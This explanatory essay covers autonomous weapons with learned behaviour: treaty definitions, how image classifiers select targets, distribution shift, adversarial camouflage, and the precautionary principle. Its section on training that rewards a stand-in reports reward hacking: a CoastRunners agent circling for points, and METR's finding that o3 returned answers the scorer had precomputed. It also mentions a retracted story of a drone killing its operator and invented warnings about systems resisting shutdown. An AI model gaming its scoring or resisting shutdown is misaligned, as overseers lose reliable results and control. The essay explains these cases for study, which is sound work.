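# The precautionary principle and controls before deployment for autonomous weapons with learned behaviour

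## What is an autonomous weapon with learned behaviour?

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A landmine is an old, simple example, which explodes under pressure no matter who applies it. Newer weapons differ in how they distinguish targets from everything else. Some use a neural network, whose behaviour is learned through training on images or simulated flights. Because no engineer wrote down the rules it follows, nobody can read through them before the weapon is used.

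Governments have to decide what to check, limit or forbid before anyone switches on a weapon whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. The precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious threat does not justify failing to act against it. Applying it to weapons depends first on which ones count as autonomous weapons with learned behaviour, and on how such a weapon gets from a camera image to an attack.

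### Two official definitions

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a working description of lethal autonomous weapon systems by consensus. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty through which states discuss these systems. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, quotes the description. Such a system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of" identifying and selecting a target and then engaging it with fatal results, all without "intervention by a human being operating the system".

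A 2023 Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this as the standard view. A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator watches it and can override it.

The obvious difference is that the Pentagon's wording has no condition about death, so it covers even a weapon that only ever destroys unmanned radars. The gap is narrower in practice. Hours before the adoption, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of attack. Neither what the weapon was designed for nor its main function matters. A weapon that can kill is therefore still covered when its crew uses it on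 an empty truck.

Both sides of the argument over lethality criticised this. In the debate of 31 August recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama's delegate objected to a proposed reference to lethal force because a civilian might lose a limb and survive, and the law of war protects civilians from injury too. Lundgren and Wood think the adopted wording is far too broad, because even a system built to shoot down missiles can kill when the debris lands on a town. The capability reading answers most of Panama's objection, since a warhead that can take off a limb can usually kill, but it strengthens Lundgren and Wood's.

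"Operating together" is the looser phrase, and it may matter more. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), used "functionally integrated combination". The chair replaced this on 31 August, explaining that the simpler words meant the same thing and avoided a term that delegations understood in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Under the older wording, a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to function. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, since the battery can fire without the data.

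In a networked system, one drone might film a vehicle, a server elsewhere classify the image and a third machine fire. These machines operate together, but they may swap roles from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to list in advance which combination makes up "the weapon". Sari points out that states might then have to review sensors and analysis software under their legal duty to review new weapons, and that it is unclear whether they meant to. This matters for learned behaviour because the trained neural network may be on the server, and its owner may replace it without changing the munition.

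The experts also disagreed about how much of the target selection a human must do before a weapon no longer counts as autonomous. The chair explained that a weapon still counts if a person sets only a category of target, such as "tanks", because the system still works out which objects to attack. It does not count if personnel choose a particular target or formation themselves. Ireland's delegate called this exception a loophole, because the human's assessment becomes more out of date the longer the weapon flies or lies dormant after the choice. Czechia, by contrast, wanted to avoid wording that would automatically include missile defences, which have to react within strict time limits.

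The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, had urged states in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) not to narrow the July draft of the description. The ICRC's own definition, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), is the most useful for understanding how these weapons work. It covers weapons that strike when sensor information matches a generalized "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, whether or not they use artificial intelligence.

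### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a small armed drone is searching a stretch of road for tanks. The figures below are invented, but the sequence of steps is typical of an image classifier.

The computer receives the camera's picture as a grid of numbers. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 1.2 million numbers. A neural network passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters. There are often millions of them, and together they determine the network's output for any given picture.

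What comes out is one raw score per class. Say the network has four classes and yields 4.0 for tank, 2.5 for truck, 1.0 for bus and 0 for background. A standard formula, the softmax, turns raw scores into shares that add up to one:

$p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ is its share. Tank gets 0.77, truck 0.17, bus 0.04 and background 0.01. The 0.77 can be read as a 77% chance that this is a tank only if someone has checked, in conditions like those on this road, that about 77% of objects scoring 0.77 are tanks. The shares also always add up to one, so if the camera sees a combine harvester, which has no class here, the full share is still divided among these four classes.

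The software then compares the score with a threshold chosen by a person. With a threshold of 0.7 it labels the object a tank, but with 0.9 it does not, and the drone flies on. Most designs would add hand-written conditions, such as requiring the object to lie inside a permitted area or keep its score over several frames. If everything passes, the software selects the object, steers towards it and sets off the warhead. These steps correspond to identifying, selecting and engaging in the official definitions. In law, whoever launched the drone had already made the decision to attack. The ICRC firmly maintains that machines carry out technical tasks, while humans decide on attacks and are accountable for them.

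A false positive occurs when the system labels something as a target that is not one, such as a truck that it mistakes for a tank. A false negative occurs when it misses a real tank. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. No threshold eliminates both unless the network separates the classes perfectly.

The harm a given error rate causes depends on which vehicles are on the road. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks and the other 980 are civilian, a network that detects 90% of the tanks and mislabels 1% of the civilian vehicles as tanks will flag 18 tanks and about 10 civilian vehicles. More than a third of the vehicles it flags are then civilian, even though its false positive rate is only 1%. On a road with only military traffic, the same network would flag no civilian vehicles.

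### Where the parameters come from

The network's parameters come from training rather than being entered by hand. Engineers collect pictures, and people label them ("tank", "truck"). The network starts with more or less random parameters, so its first scores are useless. For each picture, a program computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct class got a low share. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of that share. If the object scored above was a truck, the loss is $-\ln 0.17$, or about 1.8. If truck had received 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.1.

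The program then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves each parameter a small step in that direction. This update is written $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. After enough repetitions over enough pictures, the shares are mostly right on the training images.

Steering can also be learned. In reinforcement learning, a simulated drone flies repeatedly, a program awards points for good outcomes, and the parameters shift towards whatever earned more points. In both methods, the engineers specify the goal and supply the examples, but the resulting parameters contain no explicit rule such as "a tank has tracks and a turret". The network may have learned to recognise tanks by their tracks and turrets, but it may also have learned to rely on mud if the tanks in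 the pictures were muddier than the trucks.

### Hand-written, frozen, still learning

People use "AI weapon" for machines that work in very different ways, and much of the dispute about definitions comes from mixing them up.

A hand-coded weapon follows rules that someone wrote. A ship's defensive gun, for example, might fire at anything on a collision course that exceeds a set speed. The rule may be bad, and the gun may hit the wrong thing, but an inspector can read the rule and work out what the gun will do for a given radar track.

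A frozen network is trained before use and does not learn afterwards. The drone takes off with the same parameters that the engineers tested, and they do not change before impact. Given the same input, the network normally gives the same scores. It is still hard to predict, because nobody can try every input and the battlefield may differ from the training pictures.

A system that keeps learning in use changes its own parameters after activation, so for testing purposes it is no longer the weapon that was approved. The ICRC singles out such systems because a weapon whose functioning can change after an attack begins may apply force in circumstances the user did not foresee. The ICRC concludes that these weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already unlawful.

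Some definitions make self-modification part of autonomy. Under a 2022 proposal by Taddeo and Blanchard, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites itself could hardly pass the testing that the law requires, so such a definition settles the legal debate in advance. This is slightly unfair to the proposal, because changing the rules is optional and a change of internal state can be as small as a counter going up by one. But the objection is sound against any definition that does require learning in use.

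Such a definition would also exclude most existing autonomous weapons. Mines, sensor-fused munitions, close-in guns on ships, active protection systems on vehicles and certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until a target appears) all meet the ICRC's definition or have modes that do, and none of them needs to learn while in use. Trained drones probably won't learn in flight either, because a drone that destroys itself on impact gets no feedback on whether it identified its target correctly. Engineers instead retrain the network in a workshop on new footage and load the next version. Each version is fixed once loaded, but new versions can still arrive faster than anyone tests them.

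A demanding definition can also be politically useful. British doctrine once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and the same document declared that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the UK defined the term this way to support that claim.

### What is in the field

Most autonomous weapons in service are defensive and have narrow uses. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can step in. It also sees militaries relaxing these practices as they bring AI into targeting and buy more offensive systems.

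The best-known newer cases come from the war in Ukraine. Jamming there often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone in the last stretch of an attack, and several companies sell kits that take over at that point. Auterion, an American-German firm, announced in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 of them. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and the kit keeps the camera on it and steers the drone in, with or without a signal. The company presents the visual tracking as the kit's AI component. Outsiders rely mainly on the company for information about how the tracking performs when there is smoke, a decoy or a similar vehicle alongside.

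A weapon that tracks a vehicle chosen by a human is not autonomous by most definitions. The ICRC explicitly says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not count. But if the tracker loses the marked vehicle behind a building and starts following a different one on the far side, the weapon has in effect selected a target itself.

Russia's V2U drone, by contrast, would fit both official definitions if Ukraine's account of it is correct. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said the drone could search for and select targets on its own, using a small commercial AI computer on board, and navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. This account comes from Russia's enemy, not the drone's maker. A processor in the wreckage shows that the drone could run a neural network, but not which classes of object the network could recognise, where its threshold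 was set or how often the drone attacked without a pilot choosing the target.

### Distinction and proportionality

Whether a strike by any of these weapons is lawful depends on two rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

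A class score is not enough to apply either rule. A score of 0.77 for "tank" is relevant to distinction, but a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender may get the same score. The score doesn't help assess proportionality, which depends on who is near the tank and the military value of destroying it that day. People must make these judgements, and with an autonomous weapon they must make them early. On the ICRC's reading, which not everyone shares, each strike is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. On that reading, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

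## Why can such a weapon act in ways its makers did not expect?

A commander who must judge every possible strike before launch needs to know how the weapon will behave afterwards, which is often hard when its behaviour is learned. People usually call such weapons "unpredictable", but that word covers several problems that need different remedies.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

The makers of a drone that searches a road for tanks may not know how often it will mistake a truck for a tank there. They may know the rate, say one truck in a hundred, but not which trucks it will mistake. Or they may have a recording of a strike on a truck and still be unable to explain why the network gave the truck a high score for "tank".

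A weapon can have one of these problems without the others. An artillery crew knows from firing tables how widely its shells scatter, but not where the next one will land. Wind or a worn barrel often explains a stray shot. Engineers can feed the recorded picture back into a frozen network and get the same wrong score every time, yet find no reason that would help them predict the next mistake. The error rate matters most for the decision to launch, because a commander can't weigh the risk of hitting a truck against the value of the attack without knowing how large that risk is.

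Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from two studies. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate properties. An AI system should do what people expect, and people should be able to understand why it does so. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) names the "predictability problem" and defines predictability as how far one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" The definition covers correct outcomes as well as errors, because a system can work as designed and still produce a result that nobody foresaw or wanted.

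In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the weapons-law organisation Article 36 argues for a legal requirement of explicability, which would prohibit some kinds of system outright. Explicability would help an investigator after a strike, but it would not by itself lower the error rate, since a network can make mistakes that are easy to explain.

### New places and new cameras

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on 35 detectors that find landmines lying on the ground. They trained every detector on photographs, taken in Italy, of two types of replica or inert mines. They then tested it on other Italian photographs and on photographs from the United States, where the terrain, camera angle and distance also differed.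 They scored each detector from 0 to 1, combining how many mines it found with how many of its detections were right.

| Detector | Score in Italy | Score in the US | Share of mines found in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 40% |
| YOLO26-Nano | 0.874 | 0.235 | 19% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 58% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 68% |

All 35 detection models did worse on the American pictures than on the Italian ones. YOLOv12-Small had the best score in Italy, so a buyer who saw only those results would have chosen it, but more than half of its detections in the US were wrong. RF-DETR-Large ranked eighteenth in Italy and first in the US. A buyer could not have predicted this from the Italian scores, and choosing a bigger network from the same family did not reliably help.

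Some apparent distribution shift is due to labelling errors. In the first release of these pictures, the labels for the two mine types were swapped in the American set. Undoing the swap alone raised the average score of five detectors on that set from about 10% to 35%. After Lekhak and colleagues also corrected the other labels, a large gap remained, but it was much smaller than in the original data.

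A change of camera can be enough to make a learned system perform in ways its makers did not expect. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras with different viewpoints. On the second camera's pictures, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.690, while one trained on the first camera scored only 0.459. In the opposite direction the loss was negligible (0.614 against 0.625), an asymmetry that would probably have been hard to predict.

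One detector trained on greyscale thermal images missed 99.9% of the drones in a set of false-colour images, and about 98% of the few detections it made were false. Colour may not be the only reason, because the scenery and camera positions also differed. False detections can also rise sharply in less extreme failures. On the largest test set, 3% of detections were false for a detector trained on matching images, compared with 76% for one trained on a different set.

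These systems detect mines and drones, and armies rarely publish figures for their own target recognition. But military systems face the same problem, and their operating conditions keep changing. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the environment changes as a war goes on, and that uniforms may change too.

Engineers can anticipate some of this behaviour. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, generated 5,453 artificial aerial pictures covering 304 combinations of conditions such as scene, season and weather. Vehicle detectors did badly on the artificial city and industrial scenes, and they had the same weaknesses on real photographs. Adding roughly 2,000 real pictures of a weak scene type to the training data raised accuracy by up to 13%. The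 method finds only weaknesses related to the conditions that somebody thought to vary.

Knowing where the weapon will be used also helps. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, tested car detectors trained on New Zealand images in Utah, where they scored between 53 and 63 out of 100. The same types of detector scored 69 to 75 after training on artificial pictures of Utah, made by a generator that had learned from real Utah images labelled only for whether a car was present. But adaptation can also make a detector worse. With one existing method, a detector scored 29, compared with 53 for the same type without adaptation.

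Another remedy is broader training data. The detector in *LEVIRDet* (2026), trained on 159 categories of object, scored 54.6 on one unfamiliar image set where its best competitor scored 37.0, a big improvement but still far from reliable. A further option is software that raises an alarm when incoming pictures no longer resemble the training data. The alarm must come quickly, because a late one is useless for a drone a few seconds from impact. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares three such tools by how well they detect a shift and how long they take.

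### Accidental cues and deliberate deception

A network that recognises tanks by their mud is relying on an accidental cue. Nobody has traced the old story of a tank detector that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones to an actual experiment, but there are now better examples. Many thermal recordings carry on-screen text, such as the time or a temperature scale. Lenhard and colleagues found pictures in which isolated characters triggered a drone detection, which suggests that the network was using the text as a cue. They show examples but give no count, so how often this happens is unknown.

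An enemy can look for such cues on purpose. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network label it wrongly. The method uses the same calculus as training, but the attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the picture $x$ to increase the loss:

$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon \nabla_x L$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the step, and repeating the step lowers the score for the correct class. The attacker needs the network itself or one that behaves similarly.

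An attacker on the ground can't edit the pixels inside a drone's camera, so later work has moved to patterns that still work as paint or cloth. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a small physical test. The researchers 3D-printed 18-centimetre vehicle models, projected images onto the printed scenes and photographed the result. With aerial scenes, the detector scored every camouflaged vehicle below 0.55 under one version of the camouflage and below 0.22 under another. With everyday scenes, where the detector needed a score of 0.806 to report a vehicle, it missed all the vehicles under the first version and scored none above 0.71 under the second. The test shows that patterns designed on a computer can still work when photographed, but a few plastic models under a projector can't show how often a painted truck would escape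 detection by a drone.

People can wear such patterns too. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing designed to hide its wearer from drones and reports lower detection rates across eight detectors. Unlike earlier patterns, which were garish enough for any human observer to spot, this one blends into its surroundings.

Hiding a tank or a soldier produces false negatives, which are a problem for the attacking army. Civilians are in more danger from a decoy or pattern that draws a weapon towards a place where they are. Deception also makes the measured error rate unreliable, because that rate is an average over pictures taken in ordinary conditions, and an enemy will pick the conditions in which the network fails.

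### Training that rewards a stand-in

Training adjusts the model using only the loss or the points, so anything they leave out does not affect the result. In the image classifier described earlier, giving a truck a low share adds the same amount to the loss whether the truck is carrying ammunition or wounded civilians.

The gap between what the makers expect and what the weapon does can be wider when steering and attack decisions are learned. Suppose that a simulated drone earns 100 points for hitting a tank and loses one point per second of flight. If it attacks at first sight, it needs 5 seconds and hits a real tank 80% of the time, for an average of 80 − 5 = 75 points. If it circles for a better look, it needs 30 seconds and hits a real tank 95% of the time, for an average of 95 − 30 = 65. Training will favour attacking at first sight, even though the engineers penalised flight time only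 to save fuel. If they had also deducted 200 points for hitting the wrong vehicle, the averages would be 35 and 55, and training would favour the second look.

The classic demonstration comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play it. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

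More capable systems still exploit flaws in how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had done so in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks. In one task about speeding up a program, the model found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed.

The closest military example is from August 2020, when a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program won partly with head-on gun attacks, which Air Force safety rules forbid in training. Whether those attacks were a good tactic or a defect depends on whether anyone wanted an aircraft to fly that way. The Washington defence think tank CNAS (2025) warns that new tactics from machine learning can improve a system's performance but still hinder its adoption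 if nobody considers the people who must later test and operate it.

In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept cancelling strikes that would have earned it points. This better-known story is not evidence, because he later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. The scenarios in Colijn and Podar are also invented, though one, in which a system rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire starts attacking fireworks, is a fair illustration of a bad score. Their warnings about weapons that resist being switched off apply only to systems that make plans, which an image classifier on a small drone does not do.

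### Several systems at once

Two programs can together produce a result that neither would produce alone. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software price a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27. Starting from $100, the price would pass $23 million in 52 rounds, and the real price climbed above $23 million before anyone noticed.

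People wrote both of those rules by hand, so anyone who had seen them together could have found the loop quickly. Learned behaviour has no written rule to read. In war, the second system also belongs to the enemy, and neither army will share its software with the other for testing.

Experiments therefore rely on stand-ins. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model play eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three starting situations. All five escalated, even from a peaceful start, in patterns that were hard to predict. The set-up does not separate the effect of interaction from a tendency to escalate that each model might show alone, and the models are now several generations old.

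AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that simulations of this kind study a decision no government will hand to a machine. That objection is reasonable for nuclear launch, but the same article lists machine speed among the ways AI could make war more likely, and speed is what matters when armed drones meet automated defences. UNIDIR (2023) describes how a system that is not robust can then malfunction, leading states to miscalculate and escalate. If one side's system acts on a false positive, the other side may think the attack was ordered.

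### Soldiers and old weapons are unpredictable too

A weapon's hardware still limits what it can do. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second for 15 minutes can't go further than 18 kilometres, and with one warhead it can make only one strike. The network may pick the wrong object, but the battery limits how far away that object can be, and the explosive charge limits the damage.

People make serious mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Hand-written rules do not guarantee good behaviour either. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Holland Michel, quoted by UNIDIR, grants that all complex weapons fail but calls autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".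 "Unique" is too strong, since a frightened soldier can also fail in wide and unforeseeable ways.

The more convincing difference is that copies fail together. Suppose 100 human crews each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a new type of ambulance for an army truck. On average one crew gets it wrong, and the chance that more than ten do is negligible. If 100 drones instead share the same frozen network, and there is a 1% chance that the network mistakes this ambulance for a truck, the average is still one error per 100. But there is a 99% chance that no drone makes the mistake and a 1% chance that all 100 do. Real drones would see the ambulance from different angles, so they would not all fail at exactly the same time, but their errors would coincide far more often than the crews' errors.

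CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) assumes a weapon that obeys the law of war under most conditions and examines what happens when it fails anyway. If weapons of the same type share a flaw, large numbers may fail at once, possibly before anyone can step in. But once engineers find and fix the flaw, they can correct every drone with one update, whereas each crew has to learn the lesson separately.

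People can imagine human errors more easily than those of a learned system. An officer knows roughly what confuses a tired soldier at dusk and can plan for it, but very few officers would guess that a system might mistake the characters of a clock display for a drone. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) concludes that autonomous systems can't always be expected to perform in use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. Even when no one can anticipate an individual error, people may still be able to estimate how often errors will occur, depending on how closely the tests resembled the war.

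### The case against generative AI in weapon control

The networks discussed so far label pictures or steer. Generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, produces new text, images or plans, and its output is sometimes made up, which engineers call hallucination. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, calls for a moratorium on all use of generative AI in weapons until engineers can predict hallucinations and developers have access to real-world test facilities.

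Cummings argues that generative AI can't reliably make the kind of judgement that war demands. In 1991 the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. American officials said it was a biological weapons facility, which people still dispute. Deciding whether to attack such a target means weighing possible deception and missing facts with no rule to follow. Cummings holds that hallucinations add uncertainty where there is already too much. She doesn't think supervision solves the problem, because operators who get many false reports under time pressure become overloaded and start accepting whatever the machine recommends.

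Her evidence is uneven. She cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 33% to 79% for newer OpenAI models, but invented references are weak evidence of how often a model would misdirect a drone. Her planning figures, such as a success rate of about 12%, also come from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and current models plan far better. She writes that neural networks give different outputs each time they run, even on the same input, which is true of chatbots that pick words partly at random but not normally of a frozen image classifier.

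In American crash reports, self-driving cars that braked for objects that were not there caused about twice as many accidents as cars that missed real ones. No model can yet predict when these false detections will occur. Cummings finds this unpredictability more troubling than the errors themselves, in both cars and weapons.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the debate about human oversight and the "red lines" of Anthropic and OpenAI in their negotiations with the Pentagon distracts from the technology's basic inaccuracy, which Khlaaf says is often 50%. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Anthropic refused to lift the safeguards that kept its model Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude removed from all military systems.

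Cummings herself raises the objection that a ban meant to guard against ignorance of how these weapons behave would preserve that ignorance. Engineers learned how common phantom braking was only once the cars were on real roads, and simulation alone would probably never bring such systems to maturity. She proposes building physical test ranges, because the public should not bear the risk of experiments with weapons. Two commentators she quotes object that human control is already "more nominal than real", so insisting on it slows the weapon down and gains little. This argument is stronger as a criticism of current practice than as a reason to trust the machine.

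The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says it is misleading for defenders to claim that the models only support human decisions, because language models are prone to overconfidence and tend towards escalation. The US Army War College distinguishes between identifying objects and generating plans. An operator can in principle check whether an object that software identified as a tank really was one, and engineers can retrain the network if it was not. A generated plan is about the future, and the usual signs of reliability, such as good data and past validation, are least useful for judging it.

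That supports treating generated plans more strictly than image labels, but it is a weaker argument for banning every use. A language model might only turn a spoken order into a search area on a map, while hand-written code rejects any area outside approved limits. A hallucination could then send the drone to the wrong field within those limits, but not outside them. Cummings's proposed moratorium would forbid even this use. It would not cover one of her own examples, in which a drone labels a truck as a tank with high confidence, because that is a mistake of ordinary computer vision.

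## What does the precautionary principle require when harm is uncertain?

Cummings would keep generative AI out of weapons until engineers can predict its hallucinations. An army that wants to use it now could reply that nobody has shown how many people those hallucinations would kill. The two sides disagree about what to do until the harm is known, and about who has to prove their case. Environmental regulators have argued over the same problem for about fifty years, and the precautionary principle came out of that argument.

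### How environmental law came to it

The principle probably began as the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of West German environmental law in the 1970s. It was a response to past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators had often ignored early warnings, such as those about asbestos and lung disease, because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. In 1987, ministers from North Sea countries agreed that they might have to limit dangerous discharges before they had clear proof of harm.

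Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) made the idea global. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation because the science is not yet fully certain. The principle doesn't specify which measures a government must take, and each state applies it according to its capabilities.

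In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators agreed on a bolder text at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened them, published it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this text, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The activity's proponent, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof, and the process of applying the principle must include those whom the activity might affect. For a weapon, that would mean including civilians in the country where an army plans to use it, and no army consults them.

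The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying the principle. Officials first identify a possible harm and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. The principle applies only if that evaluation can't determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Officials then make a political decision about how to respond, with options ranging from funding research to a total ban, which is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response. They must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new data come in. Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them, but the Commission decides case by case for other products instead of adopting Wingspread's general rule on the burden of proof. According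 to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to demonstrate a danger in most cases.

To apply any of these texts, a government has to decide how bad a threat must be, how much evidence of it is needed, what response follows and who has to supply the proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the first three the "tripod" and treats them as adjustable. For a drone that hunts tanks, the threat might be strikes on civilian vehicles, and the evidence might be image detectors' loss of accuracy in unfamiliar places. The response could be anything from another month of testing to refusing the drone, and the burden of proof could fall on the army that wants it. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics find the principle too vague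 to guide decisions, which is unsurprising given how differently people can fill in these parts.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a government can field an autonomous weapon or hold it back. Holding it back leaves the number of civilian deaths in the war unchanged. Fielding it prevents 100 civilian deaths if the weapon is reliable, but causes 1,000 additional ones if it is unreliable.

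| | Weapon is reliable | Weapon is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Field it | 100 spared | 1,000 lost |
| Hold it back | no change | no change |

If $p$ is the chance that the weapon is unreliable, the expected number of lives spared by fielding it is

$100(1 - p) - 1000p = 100 - 1100p$

This is positive only if $p$ is below 1/11, or about 9%. At 5%, fielding the weapon spares 45 people on average, and at 15% it harms an additional 65.

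If the engineers know only that $p$ lies between 1% and 30%, the expected result could be anything from 89 people spared to 230 lost. Decision theorists call this uncertainty, because the probabilities are partly or wholly unknown, and use "risk" for cases where they are known. They use "ignorance" for cases where nobody can list the possible outcomes, which can also happen with a learned system if the enemy invents a new kind of decoy. Expected value can't settle whether to deploy the weapon without a single figure for $p$. Taking the midpoint, 15.5%, would favour holding the weapon back, but nothing in the evidence makes the midpoint a better guess than 5%.

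### The weak and strong versions

Under the weak version, as in the Rio Declaration, the government can't use the lack of proof that the weapon is unreliable as a reason to take no precautions. This version doesn't determine whether to field the weapon. Critics call it trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel replies that the weak version also excludes any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. One such rule would allow restrictions only after someone had shown that their expected benefits exceed their costs. With $p$ anywhere between 1% and 30%, nobody could show that, and the weapon would stay unrestricted while the uncertainty lasted.

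The strong version of the precautionary principle, as in the Wingspread Statement, requires whoever wants to field the weapon to show that it is safe enough. The weapon's chance of failure may be anywhere from 1% to 30%. If "safe enough" means a chance below 9%, the army cannot show that the weapon meets this standard, so it stays in storage. If opponents instead had to show that the chance was above 9%, they could not do so either, and the army would field the weapon. The same evidence therefore leads to opposite outcomes, depending on who bears the burden of proof.

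According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent of a new technology only has to meet a set standard of proof, which could be the 9% in this example, so the common objection that nobody can prove a technology completely safe rests on a misconception. Requiring producers to demonstrate safety also gives them a reason to investigate, whereas they may prefer not to know about harms if their products count as safe until proven otherwise. This matters even more for weapons than for chemicals, because armies and manufacturers hold most of the test results and outsiders can rarely run their own tests.

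### Avoiding the worst outcome

Under a third version, the government compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. The worst outcome of fielding the weapon is 1,000 deaths and the worst outcome of holding it back is no change, so the government holds it back. Few people would accept maximin as a general way to make decisions, because it ignores probabilities. The government would hold the weapon back even if the chance of failure were one in a million.

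In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and those outcomes must be realistic.

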